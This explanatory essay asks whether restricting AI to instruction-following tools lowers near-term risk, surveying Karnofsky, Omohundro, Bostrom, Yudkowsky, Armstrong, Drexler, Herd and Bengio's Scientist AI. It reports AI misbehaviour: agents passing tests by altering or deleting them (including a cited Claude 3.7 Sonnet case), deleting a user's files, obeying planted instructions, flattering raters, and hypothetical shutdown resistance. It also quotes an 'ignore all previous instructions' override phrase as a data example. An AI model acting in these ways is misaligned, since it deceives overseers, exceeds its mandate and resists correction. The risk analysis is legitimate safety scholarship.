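# Whether restricting AI systems to instruction-following tools reduces near-term risk

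## What the restriction would rule out, and which harms are at stake

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that provides information or performs a limited step when asked, and leaves any further action to a person. A familiar example is a chatbot that answers questions. An AI agent, by contrast, chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach an outcome, such as planning a trip and then booking it. Most current agents run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text, with extra software that lets the model open files, browse websites or run code. An operator is the person or organisation that instructs a system and acts on its output.

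Some researchers want developers to build only tools, not systems that pursue goals over many steps. The proposal is hard to define because "agent" has no settled meaning. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, found that people apply the word to everything from programs that answer a single prompt to customer-support systems that work through many steps. The best-known textbook definition, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes thermostats.

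The word "tool" is no clearer. Margaryan (2025) argues in *AI is not an agent* that all AI is already a tool, because machines lack the forethought and intention that agency requires. The restriction discussed here would limit what developers build, but this claim about where agency lies does not. An unattended program with access to a bank account would still be a tool in Margaryan's sense.

### Three limits that share a name

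Calls to keep AI to tools run together three limits: no goals of its own, no actions without a person, and one narrow domain.

The no-goals limit applies to training, so an operator cannot tell from the screen whether a system meets it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a research plan for AI without agency, counts a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only learns how probable each label is has no goal, but it would have one if its designer gave one label double weight for no reason in the data. A language model that only predicts human text also has no goals, but according to the paper, developers usually instil some afterwards, when they train the model to follow instructions and earn human approval.

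The no-actions limit applies to a system's affordances, which are the things it can act on, such as files, networks, accounts, money and machines. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) contrasts a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes them. A developer can impose the limit by removing affordances or by requiring a person to approve or perform each consequential step. These are separate controls. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes one system that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision, and another that has many tools but repeatedly stops to consult its user.

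The narrow-domain limit restricts the system's scope. A developer trains the system for one job, such as reading medical scans or driving a car, which leaves it without knowledge of most other things.

*Superintelligent Agents* treats affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence as the three pillars of agency, and narrowness as a way to limit intelligence. It claims that removing any one pillar would mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk, the risk that people can no longer stop or correct a system. Even if that is right, removing a pillar would not necessarily reduce other harms. The paper acknowledges that a person could exploit a goal-free system to design a bioweapon or write propaganda.

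Existing systems can meet one of the limits without meeting another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score four such systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy (how far the system acts without direction), efficacy (how much it can change, and in how consequential a setting), goal complexity and generality.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
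| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tool use, a chatbot that can also operate a computer | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo, a self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The scores are the two researchers' judgements, not measurements, but small changes to them would not alter the pattern. ChatGPT-3.5 could not take actions online, yet it was among the most general systems on the list. The Waymo car does only one kind of job, but it drives in traffic with nobody at the wheel. AlphaGo clearly has a goal, to win, but it can affect only a simulated board. ChatGPT-3.5 also scores higher than AlphaGo on efficacy because people read what it writes and act on it. Barring an AI system from taking actions itself would not prevent that.

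A narrow program acting alone can do a great deal of damage without being intelligent. On 1 August 2012, while processing 212 customer orders, a defective order router at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders into the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, according to the US markets regulator, the SEC (2013). An internal system had sent 97 emails flagging an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The router would have met the narrow-domain limit and, on any ordinary reading, the no-goals limit, so only a limit on unattended action would have ruled it out.

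### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have sorted automation into levels for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, and the levels of driving automation are a later example. Mitchell and colleagues propose five levels for AI agents, based on how much control the model has over how a program runs.

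| Level | What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Its own output only | The whole program |
| Router | Which preset path the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | How the program carries out a function, including the inputs | What functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, how, and whether to go on | Which functions exist |
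| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including new code that it writes and runs | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues would rule out only the systems in the last row. They argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous systems, which they define as those that can write and execute their own code beyond constraints that people set in advance. They consider semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, to have a better balance of benefits and risks. They examine how fourteen values, from accuracy to truthfulness, fare as users cede control, and conclude that risks to people grow with autonomy, most clearly those to privacy, safety and security. Their analysis is a reasoned survey of research, products and news coverage. It doesn't count incidents, so it can suggest whether risk rises or falls between levels, but not by how much. They also find that some risks, including inaccuracy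 and misplaced trust, come with the underlying model and are present even in a simple processor.

A restriction to tools would go further than Mitchell and colleagues propose. It would also rule out multi-step agents, which they would allow under human control, and a strict version might even rule out tool calls.

The scale also doesn't measure whether anyone is watching. Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the user's role, which may be an operator directing the work, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver, or an observer with only an off-switch. They treat the choice of role as a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. A coding agent that writes and runs new programs but waits for permission each time seems to belong in the bottom row of the table, with fully autonomous agents, but it ranks below full autonomy on Feng's scale. Such differences probably explain why *Defining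 AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, can report that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation while programs that write and run their own code are common.

### One request, four arrangements

Feng and colleagues carry a single research request through their five roles, keeping the model and its equipment the same. A programming request shows the differences between the roles more clearly. A software test is a short program that runs another program and checks the result. Suppose an online shop's test requires a $50 order with a 10 percent discount to come to $45, but the shop's code returns $50. The operator, a programmer, wants the test to pass.

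A narrow checker runs the test and reports the line where the figures diverge, and the programmer decides what to do and does it. The checker can miss a faulty line or flag a correct one. The worst likely result is a wasted afternoon, or a bug that goes unnoticed because the programmer took a clean report as proof that the code was correct.

A chat assistant goes further and writes a replacement for the faulty code. That replacement might return $45 whenever the order comes to exactly $50, which would pass the test but overcharge every other customer who has a discount. Such a patch may be a mistake, or it may be reward hacking, which means earning the passing score by a route the designers did not intend. Either way, it has no effect until the programmer decides to use it and pastes it in. The same assistant could also help a different operator write code that steals the shop's card numbers,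 if the developer's safeguards failed.

An agent that needs approval for each step opens the files itself, chooses an edit, waits for approval, makes the change, and asks again before running the test. The agent chooses the steps and carries them out, but the programmer can veto them. The veto is less useful if the programmer is no longer reading closely by the twentieth request. Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping among the open problems for agents that seek approval. Another problem they list is that an agent told to ask only about consequential actions has to recognise which actions are consequential.

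Working without supervision, the agent takes the request and an account on the shop's computers, decides what to do, and continues until the failure disappears. The programmer sees the outcome. The agent may repair the discount, or it may delete the test or change the expected figure to $50. It may also alter files that other programs need, or follow instructions that an attacker planted in a document it opened. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives a more everyday example, in which a user asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files.

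The chat assistant and both agents could run on the same model. They differ in what they are able to do and how they are supervised, so a developer could switch between arrangements without retraining the model, and a no-goals limit would not distinguish them. The agent that asks first is hard to classify. It technically satisfies the no-actions limit because a person must approve every action, but it is still an agent because it chooses and carries out a series of steps. Whether a restriction should allow it depends on how well people reject actions that they shouldn't approve.

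Leading models at the end of 2026 already work as agents, and their use is growing. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, describes models that "take more consequential actions in the world" and need judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The restriction would therefore mean withdrawing agents that are already in use.

### Adding up the harm

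Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort the routes to harm mainly by who, if anyone, means ill. In misuse, the operator intends the harm and the system helps to bring it about. In misalignment, the system's behaviour pursues something that neither the developer nor the operator wanted. Then there are mistakes, where nobody intends harm and the system gives no sign of knowing better. For near-term risk, meaning harm from systems now in use or expected within a few years, this gives a simple sum:

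expected harm = M + U + E

M is the expected harm from misalignment, and U is the expected harm from misuse. E is the expected harm from honest errors that people act on, for example when a nurse gives a wrong dose because a chatbot supplied it.

Sources classify some of these harms differently. Shah and colleagues reserve "misalignment" for cases where the system knowingly goes against its developer's intent, which would make the emptied desktop a mistake. OpenAI counts it under misaligned goals, along with agents that fall for planted instructions. The sum follows OpenAI and puts whatever a system does on its own account, including blunders, under M, because observers often cannot tell an agent's blunder from a misaligned choice, and requiring a person's approval before the action is relevant to both. M also includes Knight Capital's router. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because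 they think severe harm from them is much less likely than from the other two. But they are concerned with harm to humanity at large, and ordinary near-term harm is far less severe than that, so the sum has to include E.

A restriction acts on each term differently. Let m, u and e be the fractions of M, U and E that would remain in a system that keeps to it, and let c be the share of systems that do keep to it. Then:

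harm prevented = c × [(1 − m)M + (1 − u)U + (1 − e)E]

Under a no-actions limit, m is likely to be small, since a system that cannot act cannot delete anything. The fraction u may stay close to 1, because a criminal who gets working instructions from a chatbot can carry them out by hand. And e may exceed 1, because some errors that an agent would have made itself become bad advice that a person follows, which moves the harm from M to E.

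How much harm the restriction prevents depends heavily on the mix of harms, as an example with invented figures shows. If there are 10 units of harm, with M = 2, U = 5 and E = 3, and if m = 0.2, u = 0.9, e = 1.2 and c = 0.5, the restriction prevents 0.5 × (1.6 + 0.5 − 0.6) = 0.75 units, or 7.5 percent of the total. If M and U are swapped, so that misalignment causes half of the harm, the same restriction with the same compliance prevents 1.8 units, or 18 percent. People may therefore agree about all the restriction's effects and still disagree about whether to adopt it, only because they disagree about the initial size of M.

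The terms are not independent either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making AI do what people want plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that reliably obeys will also obey the wrong person. Their conclusion concerns far more capable future agents, so it does not transfer directly to the next few years, but the mechanism does not require advanced AI. A single event can also involve both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of its developer's control. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, expect most real cases to be mixtures. They also keep a separate category, which the sum omits, for systemic risks that no single system or operator brings about, such as mass unemployment or the concentration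 of power.

The share c also rests on the unstated assumption that systems that follow the restriction are representative of all systems. This may be close enough to true for M and E, but it is doubtful for U, because an operator who means harm can look for a system whose developer ignored the restriction. The effective share for misuse would then fall well below the share for the whole market.

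## Arguments from first principles for and against tools

The best-known argument for building tools rather than agents predates the systems it now concerns. It comes from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a review of a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of future AI. The institute's researchers mostly assumed that a very capable AI would be an agent, and they hoped to find safe goals for it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that they had neglected the simpler option of building a tool. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and accepted that the institute had not answered this point in clear writing.

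### Karnofsky's tool

Karnofsky uses Google Maps as his example in a passage that another writer reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. As he understands it, the program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it. An observer could describe the program's behaviour, like any behaviour, with a utility function, a formula that scores each outcome by its desirability. But the program doesn't act to maximise that score, so nothing would lead it to trick anyone into taking a particular road.

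He then compares the instructions that a tool and an agent would run.

| Step | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given existing data D | The same |
| 2 | Report A, its likely consequences, and other actions that score well | Execute A |

If P measures how short a journey is, the tool displays a route along the ring road and the agent drives it. Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to make P large in the world, so Karnofsky concludes that describing the tool as wanting anything is a category error. It may misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but there is no reason to expect it to present the result in a deliberately deceptive way. He distinguishes this design from the "oracles" that the institute had discussed, which were either hostile agents locked in a box or agents given the goal of answering helpfully.

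Karnofsky thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle nearly any intellectual task, could also work as a tool. Almost all existing software could run this way. Watson, the IBM program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers, but it could also list its top candidates with their scores. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring options before acting. If programmers can find the point in the code where the scoring ends, they can leave out the instruction to act.

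Some critics told Karnofsky that an AI able to rewrite its own code would inevitably become an agent. He answered that programmers could run the rewriting for a set number of rounds and end up with a better tool. Others worried that a tool would have to gather data, which is itself an action. Karnofsky replied that a tool could treat its data as fixed and report what else would be worth collecting. He also argued that anyone who built an agent anyway, to get ahead of rivals, would be ignoring ordinary caution and would probably ignore research on safe goals too. He saw that as a problem for security measures.

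Karnofsky had worked much of this out a year earlier, in a phone call and then weeks of emails with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who thought the institute's work was important. The edited record, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), describes a two-line program. One line predicts the result of a hypothetical action, and the other prints the prediction.

Tallinn replied that a trivial "master" program and the predictor could together form an agent, even though the predictor itself would still have no goals. For example, the master program could repeatedly query the predictor for which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then send them. Karnofsky granted that adding such a loop was probably easy. He had earlier written that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person",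 but Waymo's self-driving cars now make that connection.

The two men agreed that the predictor would be unsafe in the wrong hands. Karnofsky called it enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, and he worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about a runaway machine. He thought it would be safe if the user had good intentions and accepted checks from other people. In terms of the sum in the first section, he expected the restriction to shrink M, the harm from misalignment, but leave U, the harm from misuse, very large.

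### Why acting on goals might be dangerous in itself

Karnofsky's distinction matters only if acting on goals carries some danger that reporting does not. The usual argument that it does comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His standard example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that plays chess. It can't play chess if it is switched off, so by its own measure it should prevent that. More computers would let it play better, so it should acquire them. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot also resists an engineer who wants it to value checkers, because it would then play less chess.

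*The Superintelligent Will*, a 2012 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave the argument its standard form. An instrumental goal is a subgoal that helps with almost any other goal, and Bostrom names five: survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An agent that doesn't value its own survival may still pursue it if surviving helps it achieve its goal. Bostrom also argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so people can't count on a more intelligent system having kinder aims.

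The argument depends on five premises, which are easier to test separately:

1. The system chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome.
2. That outcome lies partly in the future, so it depends on what the system can still do later.
3. The system's model of the world includes itself, its off-switch and the people who control it.
4. Its options include actions that would affect those things.
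5. By the system's own measure, such an action gains more than it costs.

If all five premises hold, the system will resist being switched off, whether its goal is chess or curing malaria. Let p be the chance that the operator switches the robot off, V the number of games it would otherwise play, and k the number of games it must give up to prevent this. If the precaution is sure to work, the last premise holds when pV is greater than k. With invented figures of p = 0.01, V = 10,000 and k = 20, the robot would give up 20 games to avoid an expected loss of 100. If its whole job is a match of five games, pV is only 0.05 and the precaution isn't worth taking.

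Short, bounded tasks therefore weaken the incentive, which counts in favour of tools that perform one step and stop. But a modest goal may not be enough. In Bostrom's example, an agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources forever to recount them, since each recount slightly raises the probability that there are 32. It would stop only if further counting had some downside according to its own goals. Bostrom also notes that an agent may not find extra resources worth pursuing if it has strong competitors or lacks the technology to acquire resources easily. We can use his argument to predict what kinds of things an agent will seek, but not what it will do to get them. He focuses mainly on a hypothetical superintelligence because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that such subgoals would help.

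Premise 1 has the weakest support. Omohundro argues that a system with inconsistent preferences will waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in a circle. He expects a self-improving system to remove such faults until it behaves as though it were maximising a utility function. But Bostrom points out that an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it does not expect to meet anyone ready to exploit them. Karnofsky objects more simply that Omohundro's paper defines an artificial intelligence as something with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. This objection is fair, because the argument explains what goals lead to but gives little reason to think that an intelligent system must have them.

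Critics have also disputed premises 3 and 4. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, objects that an algorithm's goals mean nothing outside the search space its designers defined. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which can choose only among legal moves, none of which involves the power switch. The objection is less convincing for a language model that can run commands on a computer, because its training text contains many references to servers, passwords and shutdowns, and its commands can affect all of them.

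Each of the three limits from the first section removes a different premise. A system with no goals fails premise 1, a narrow system fails premise 3, and a system that cannot take actions fails premise 4. The argument needs all of its premises, so in principle any one of these limits would stop it. The limit on actions is incomplete, though, because a system can still affect the world through people who act on what it writes.

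### Plans that nobody can check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied to Karnofsky in 2012. He objected that "just show people the plan" sounds safe in English but no longer does once someone tries to write the program. He did not claim that tools were the wrong design.

In the emails with Tallinn, Karnofsky had sketched a loop that goes through every possible action, predicts and scores its outcome, and reports the best one. No computer could finish that loop for open-ended problems. A real planner has to use shortcuts to search a tiny part of the possibilities, so its answer depends on those shortcuts as well as on the user's request. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A planner that improved on such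 work would have to do original research and write its own code, which would make it much less like Google Maps.

The second step, the report, is no easier. A full explanation of one move by Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would be a tree of billions of positions. A planner might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that it predicts will cure cancer, and biologists might be unable to confirm even that the protein folds as predicted. They could still make the protein and test it cautiously, so people can sometimes check a result when they cannot follow the reasoning behind it. Such a check is much harder when the plan works only if it is carried out in full, or when it can work only once.

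If the designers then require plans that people can understand, the program has to score explanations by how they change the reader's beliefs, which brings back what Karnofsky had left out. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and dies by suicide, which makes the prediction true and eliminates the disease at no cost.

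These two objections rest on different assumptions. The objection about the unreadable plan assumes only that an operator acts on something he or she cannot check. This already happens, as when the programmer in the first section pasted in a faulty discount patch, and it requires no deception. In the sum, this objection is mostly a reason to expect a larger E, the harm from errors that people act on.

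The manipulative report requires a process that selects reports for their effect on the reader. Google Maps has no such process, but chat models have a weak form of it, because developers train them to earn human approval, which rewards wording that raters like even when it is inaccurate. This is a route to implicit agency, or goal-directed behaviour that training produced and no designer specified. The patient's case requires much more than flattery, because the system would have to predict one reader's reaction and choose its words to bring about a result in the world. That form of the objection applies to stronger systems, or to ones that developers have trained on the outcomes of their advice.

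Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't think like its users either, yet its makers built a display that people can use. Yudkowsky thought the comparison was too easy and mentioned that the winning entry in a Netflix competition to predict film ratings had blended 107 algorithms. Language models have turned out closer to Yudkowsky's description. They do not keep a list of scored options that a programmer could print, and a model's explanation of its answer is more output from the same process.

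Yudkowsky also disputed the idea that software is naturally a tool. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust the fuel mix without human approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People notice software that asks for their approval and forget software that acts without it, such as Knight Capital's order router.

### When the best plan is to let the tool act

A tool can recommend a plan that is honest and easy to follow but still undoes the restriction. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, asks what a very capable tool would recommend if its user wanted the best plan for reaching some goal. A good plan makes full use of the user's resources, such as money, energy and influence. The AI itself is one of these resources and may be the most effective. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that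 goal, and this plan gets better as the tool becomes more capable. The plan could also do this less directly, by copying the software into another design or by getting people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

The argument requires that the tool consider plans that involve itself, that it rank them by results with no penalty for giving up human control, and that somebody then carry the plan out. One reader suggested telling the tool to do a finite job and stop, but before stopping it could still describe a plan that makes it an agent. In the discussion below the essay, a defender of the argument, apparently Armstrong, says that it certainly holds in a toy setup but leaves open how far it extends to real systems.

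Armstrong adds that the tool might conceal this part of its plan, depending on how its designers had programmed its preferences. This version of the argument depends on the system already having preferences about which plan its user adopts, so it cannot show that a system without such preferences would acquire them. It applies to much stronger systems, or to tools that are already agents.

The milder version of the argument does not assume that the AI has preferences, and it already applies. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a chatbot how to keep prices below those of forty competitors. A sensible answer is to run a program that checks the competitors' websites every hour, passes the figures to a language model and changes the prices. The advice is honest and probably good, and a shopkeeper who follows it has an agent. The chatbot's advice may not be necessary, since many people will think of this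 themselves. The program is an example of Tallinn's master program, used for profit. A no-actions limit that binds only the model's developer would not prevent this, because the operator supplies the program that acts on the model's output.

### Many services and no single agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, offered a different reason to think that the world could do without general agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each do a bounded job, such as translating, designing circuits, or checking those designs for faults. The collection is general because it includes the service of developing new services. When someone needs something done that no existing system can do, the development services build and test one that can.

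AI research consists of tasks such as proposing designs, running experiments and comparing results. Automating those tasks one at a time would speed up progress without an AI that rewrites itself, which was long assumed to be necessary for rapid improvement. The improvements would go into products that people choose to release, and no single system would be improving itself in pursuit of its own aims. Drexler makes a similar point about planning, where several systems can propose plans, others can criticise them, and people can choose, without any system needing a stake in which plan wins.

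Drexler's case requires that large tasks can be divided into bounded ones without losing much, and that something other than an AI holds the overall purpose. The second condition is more fragile. If one service draws up a plan, a second carries it out, and a third measures the result and sends the measurement straight back to the first, together they form an agent, even though each service is bounded and has no goal beyond its own job. Having a person in the loop prevents this but slows the process. Drexler did not claim that services would stop people from building agents, and his model allows for agents as one more product. The model supports the claim that society could get most of what it wants from AI without agents, which is more relevant to how much benefit society would lose under the restriction than to how much harm the restriction would prevent.

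### Following instructions as a target

A developer who accepts that AI systems will become agents might still try to make them obedient. Seth Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, expects companies to do this. He thinks that a tool smart enough to wield itself "will immediately be told to", so he proposes giving the resulting agent the goal of doing what its human principal (the person in charge) says, as that person meant it, and checking before doing anything consequential.

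Herd compares an instruction-following AI system to a good employee. A good employee who is asked to raise sales of one product does not do it by ruining sales of another, because the boss might not want that. If asked to set up a European division, the employee shows the boss plans before spending the budget. Herd argues that instruction-following is easier to aim for than human values because nobody has to settle what is good for the far future before switching the system on. He estimates that language models already understand what people mean more than 90 percent of the time. Mistakes are also easier to repair, because people can tell the system to stop, instruct it to be honest about what it is doing, ask how it would interpret a command, and retrain it if they dislike the answer.

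All of that assumes that AI improves slowly enough for people to keep asking. It also leaves power with whoever gives the instructions. A comment on Herd's 2024 essay predicts that people will buy AI services that serve their own goals and not those of humanity as a whole. This is roughly what Drexler's economy would look like once customers' choices are taken into account.

A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd (2025) thought developers were more likely to rely on instruction-following than he had previously believed, but that it would be harder to make work. Current training rewards a model for completing the latest instruction. If that becomes the model's strongest goal, a shutdown or a new instruction is an obstacle to it, so the instrumental-goal argument applies to obedient systems too. Herd suggested standing orders that rank shutdown first,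 openness to new instructions second and the current task third, but he admitted that this felt like a clumsy hack.

He also argues that a system has to recognise its principal, and that determined users can "jailbreak" every current language model, getting it to ignore its developer's rules. Training a system to be more obedient may make it obey those users more too. If many people control such systems, some will give foolish or malicious orders. He adds that developers train models not only to obey but also to predict text, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems, and nobody can be sure how a system with a long memory would reconcile those aims.

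The doubts about jailbreaks and bad orders apply to present systems and fall under misuse. Whether a system resists shutdown depends on what training has produced, which can't be determined by argument alone. A reader asked Herd whether one could instruct such a system to act autonomously and do the right thing. The definition of instruction-following allows this, because obedience determines whose purposes a system serves but doesn't limit how much it does by itself.

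### How the predictions turned out

Language models became general before they became agents. By the early 2020s a single model could write essays, answer legal questions and draft computer code, but it did nothing between prompts. This favours Karnofsky over Yudkowsky, who had argued in an earlier essay that even a machine that only answered questions would need goals to decide how to think. It only partly favours Drexler, because general ability arrived without a general agent but in one large model rather than a collection of specialised services.

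The way developers built these systems, however, counts against Karnofsky's argument. He had told Tallinn that people would probably have to understand general intelligence before they could program it, as they had with chess. Instead, developers trained enormous networks on text and got abilities they could not fully explain. These networks also lacked the separate scoring step that was supposed to make a tool transparent.

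Companies then trained the models to act. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects their announcements. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the first agents to "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft and Google promoted agents at their 2025 conferences. Tallinn had anticipated this in 2011, writing that competing groups would want to minimise the time their systems spent waiting for a human. The essayist Gwern Branwen later argued that agents would outcompete tools. Large companies released agents openly because customers wanted them, whereas Karnofsky had imagined that only a reckless programmer would release one to gain power.

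The same fact gives only limited support to Armstrong. Tools did become agents, but by the route that doesn't require a tool to scheme or want to change. People saw that a model would be more useful if it could act, so they built the loop and the training for it.

There is some evidence that training for results produces aims nobody chose. The supplement cites Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model that sometimes passed software tests by returning the expected values or altering the tests, which nobody at Anthropic had asked it to do. This behavior, called reward hacking, supports Tallinn's suspicion that a system can have implicit goals that its designers never wrote down. It is much weaker evidence for the instrumental-goal argument, because a model can cheat on a test without seeking survival or resources.

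If developers removed an agent's affordances, it would become a chatbot again and satisfy the no-actions limit. It would still not be Karnofsky's tool, because it would keep whatever tendencies it picked up in agentic training, when developers were rewarding it for results. To satisfy the no-goals limit, developers would have to train a different kind of system from the start, such as the goal-free predictor that Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose in *Superintelligent Agents*.

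## A predictor designed to have no goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural-network methods behind current AI, has proposed a system called Scientist AI that would estimate how likely statements are to be true, without preferring any outcome of its answers. To build it, he launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). In October 2026 he wrote of "new and amplified harms from leading models" in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026).

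In 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* set out the proposal at length, without equations. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) then argued mathematically in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this kind of training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system.

### Why an obedient assistant may still have goals

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that developers who train a model to please people also train it to "care" about the consequences of its outputs, in the minimal sense that those consequences influence what it outputs. By this argument, a chat assistant trained to please people would care about consequences even if it only answers questions and looks like a tool.

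Suppose a user asks an assistant to review a business plan with a serious flaw. During training, people rated flattering answers to such requests four out of five and frank answers three, so the developer's software adjusted the model to flatter more. Because the scores depended on how answers affected readers, the model now tends to choose words that please the reader, although its instructions don't tell it to. This is a mild case of implicit agency, which Bengio and colleagues warn may not be detectable in the system's output.

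Goal-directed behavior may also come from an earlier stage of training. Before a language model is trained to give responses people approve of, it learns to continue text written by people, who flatter, bargain and protect themselves. The model learns those patterns along with the facts, and a prompt can lead it to write as a character with goals of its own.

The evidence for this premise is good in the case of flattery, which researchers have documented in many models. Bengio and colleagues posit the broader claim, that implicit agency is the root cause of misalignment in general, but do not try to prove it. Even the mild version is enough to make an obedient assistant violate the no-goals limit.

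### Sorting facts from claims

Scientist AI would differ from a language model in its training data. Before training, a program would sort every source into two kinds of record, a step called contextualization. It would enter direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results as facts, and everything else as a record that a certain person or organisation said something at a certain time and place.

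| Source text | What goes into the dataset | What the system still has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A weather station's average temperature for Zagreb in 2024 | The measurement, as a fact | Nothing |
| A Flat Earth Society page on why things fall | That the society said this in 2025 | Whether it is true |
| "Red is the best color" | That a certain person said so | What that person prefers |
| "Ignore all previous instructions" | That somebody wrote these words | Why they wrote them |

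The sorting turns a doubtful claim into a reliable record that someone made it, since the society did publish its page even if the page is wrong. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with statements that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on that text would start to repeat them. A system trained on the sorted version would learn more about the people who make such statements. Similarly, it would treat a story about a robot that fights to stay switched on as evidence about the story's author, and would have no reason to act it out.

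Nobody has published a program that does this sorting. Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but leave the algorithm open. As a safeguard, they propose that the program store a source as a claim unless it is a measurement, a computation or a proof. They expect occasional errors, which they would handle with data checks and by having the system abstain when its confidence is low.

The line between facts and claims is hard to draw even in LawZero's own examples. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among factual statements, and the technical paper treats "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, but the same paper says that scientific theories should enter as claims. Somebody therefore has to decide when a finding has become a fact. Storing a falsehood as a fact is a more serious mistake than storing a true finding as a claim, because the system has to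 treat the falsehood as certain but can still work out that the claim is true.

The online essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system trained on human text can always play a malicious character. The Scientist AI proposal relies on contextualization to answer this, so the objection will remain open until someone builds and tests the sorting program.

### Estimating whether a statement is true

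The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In LawZero's example, it gives a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Language models also calculate probabilities, but of which words come next. If most people who write about a subject repeat a myth, the myth is a likely continuation even though it is false.

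Most statements people want to ask about will never appear in the data as facts, so the training treats the truth of a claim as a hidden cause of what people wrote. When the data records that a laboratory reported a result, the system must consider the explanation that the result is true alongside others, such as that the laboratory made a mistake.

In an invented example, two laboratories report that a drug lowers blood pressure. Before the reports, the chance that it works was 20 percent. Each laboratory had a 90 percent chance of reporting success if the drug works and a 30 percent chance if it doesn't. The chance that the drug works and both report success is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162, and the chance that it doesn't work and both report success is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.072. Given both reports, the chance that it works is therefore 0.162 / (0.162 + 0.072), or 69 percent. If the second laboratory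 had copied the first, there would be only one piece of evidence and the chance would be 43 percent, so the records need to include sources.

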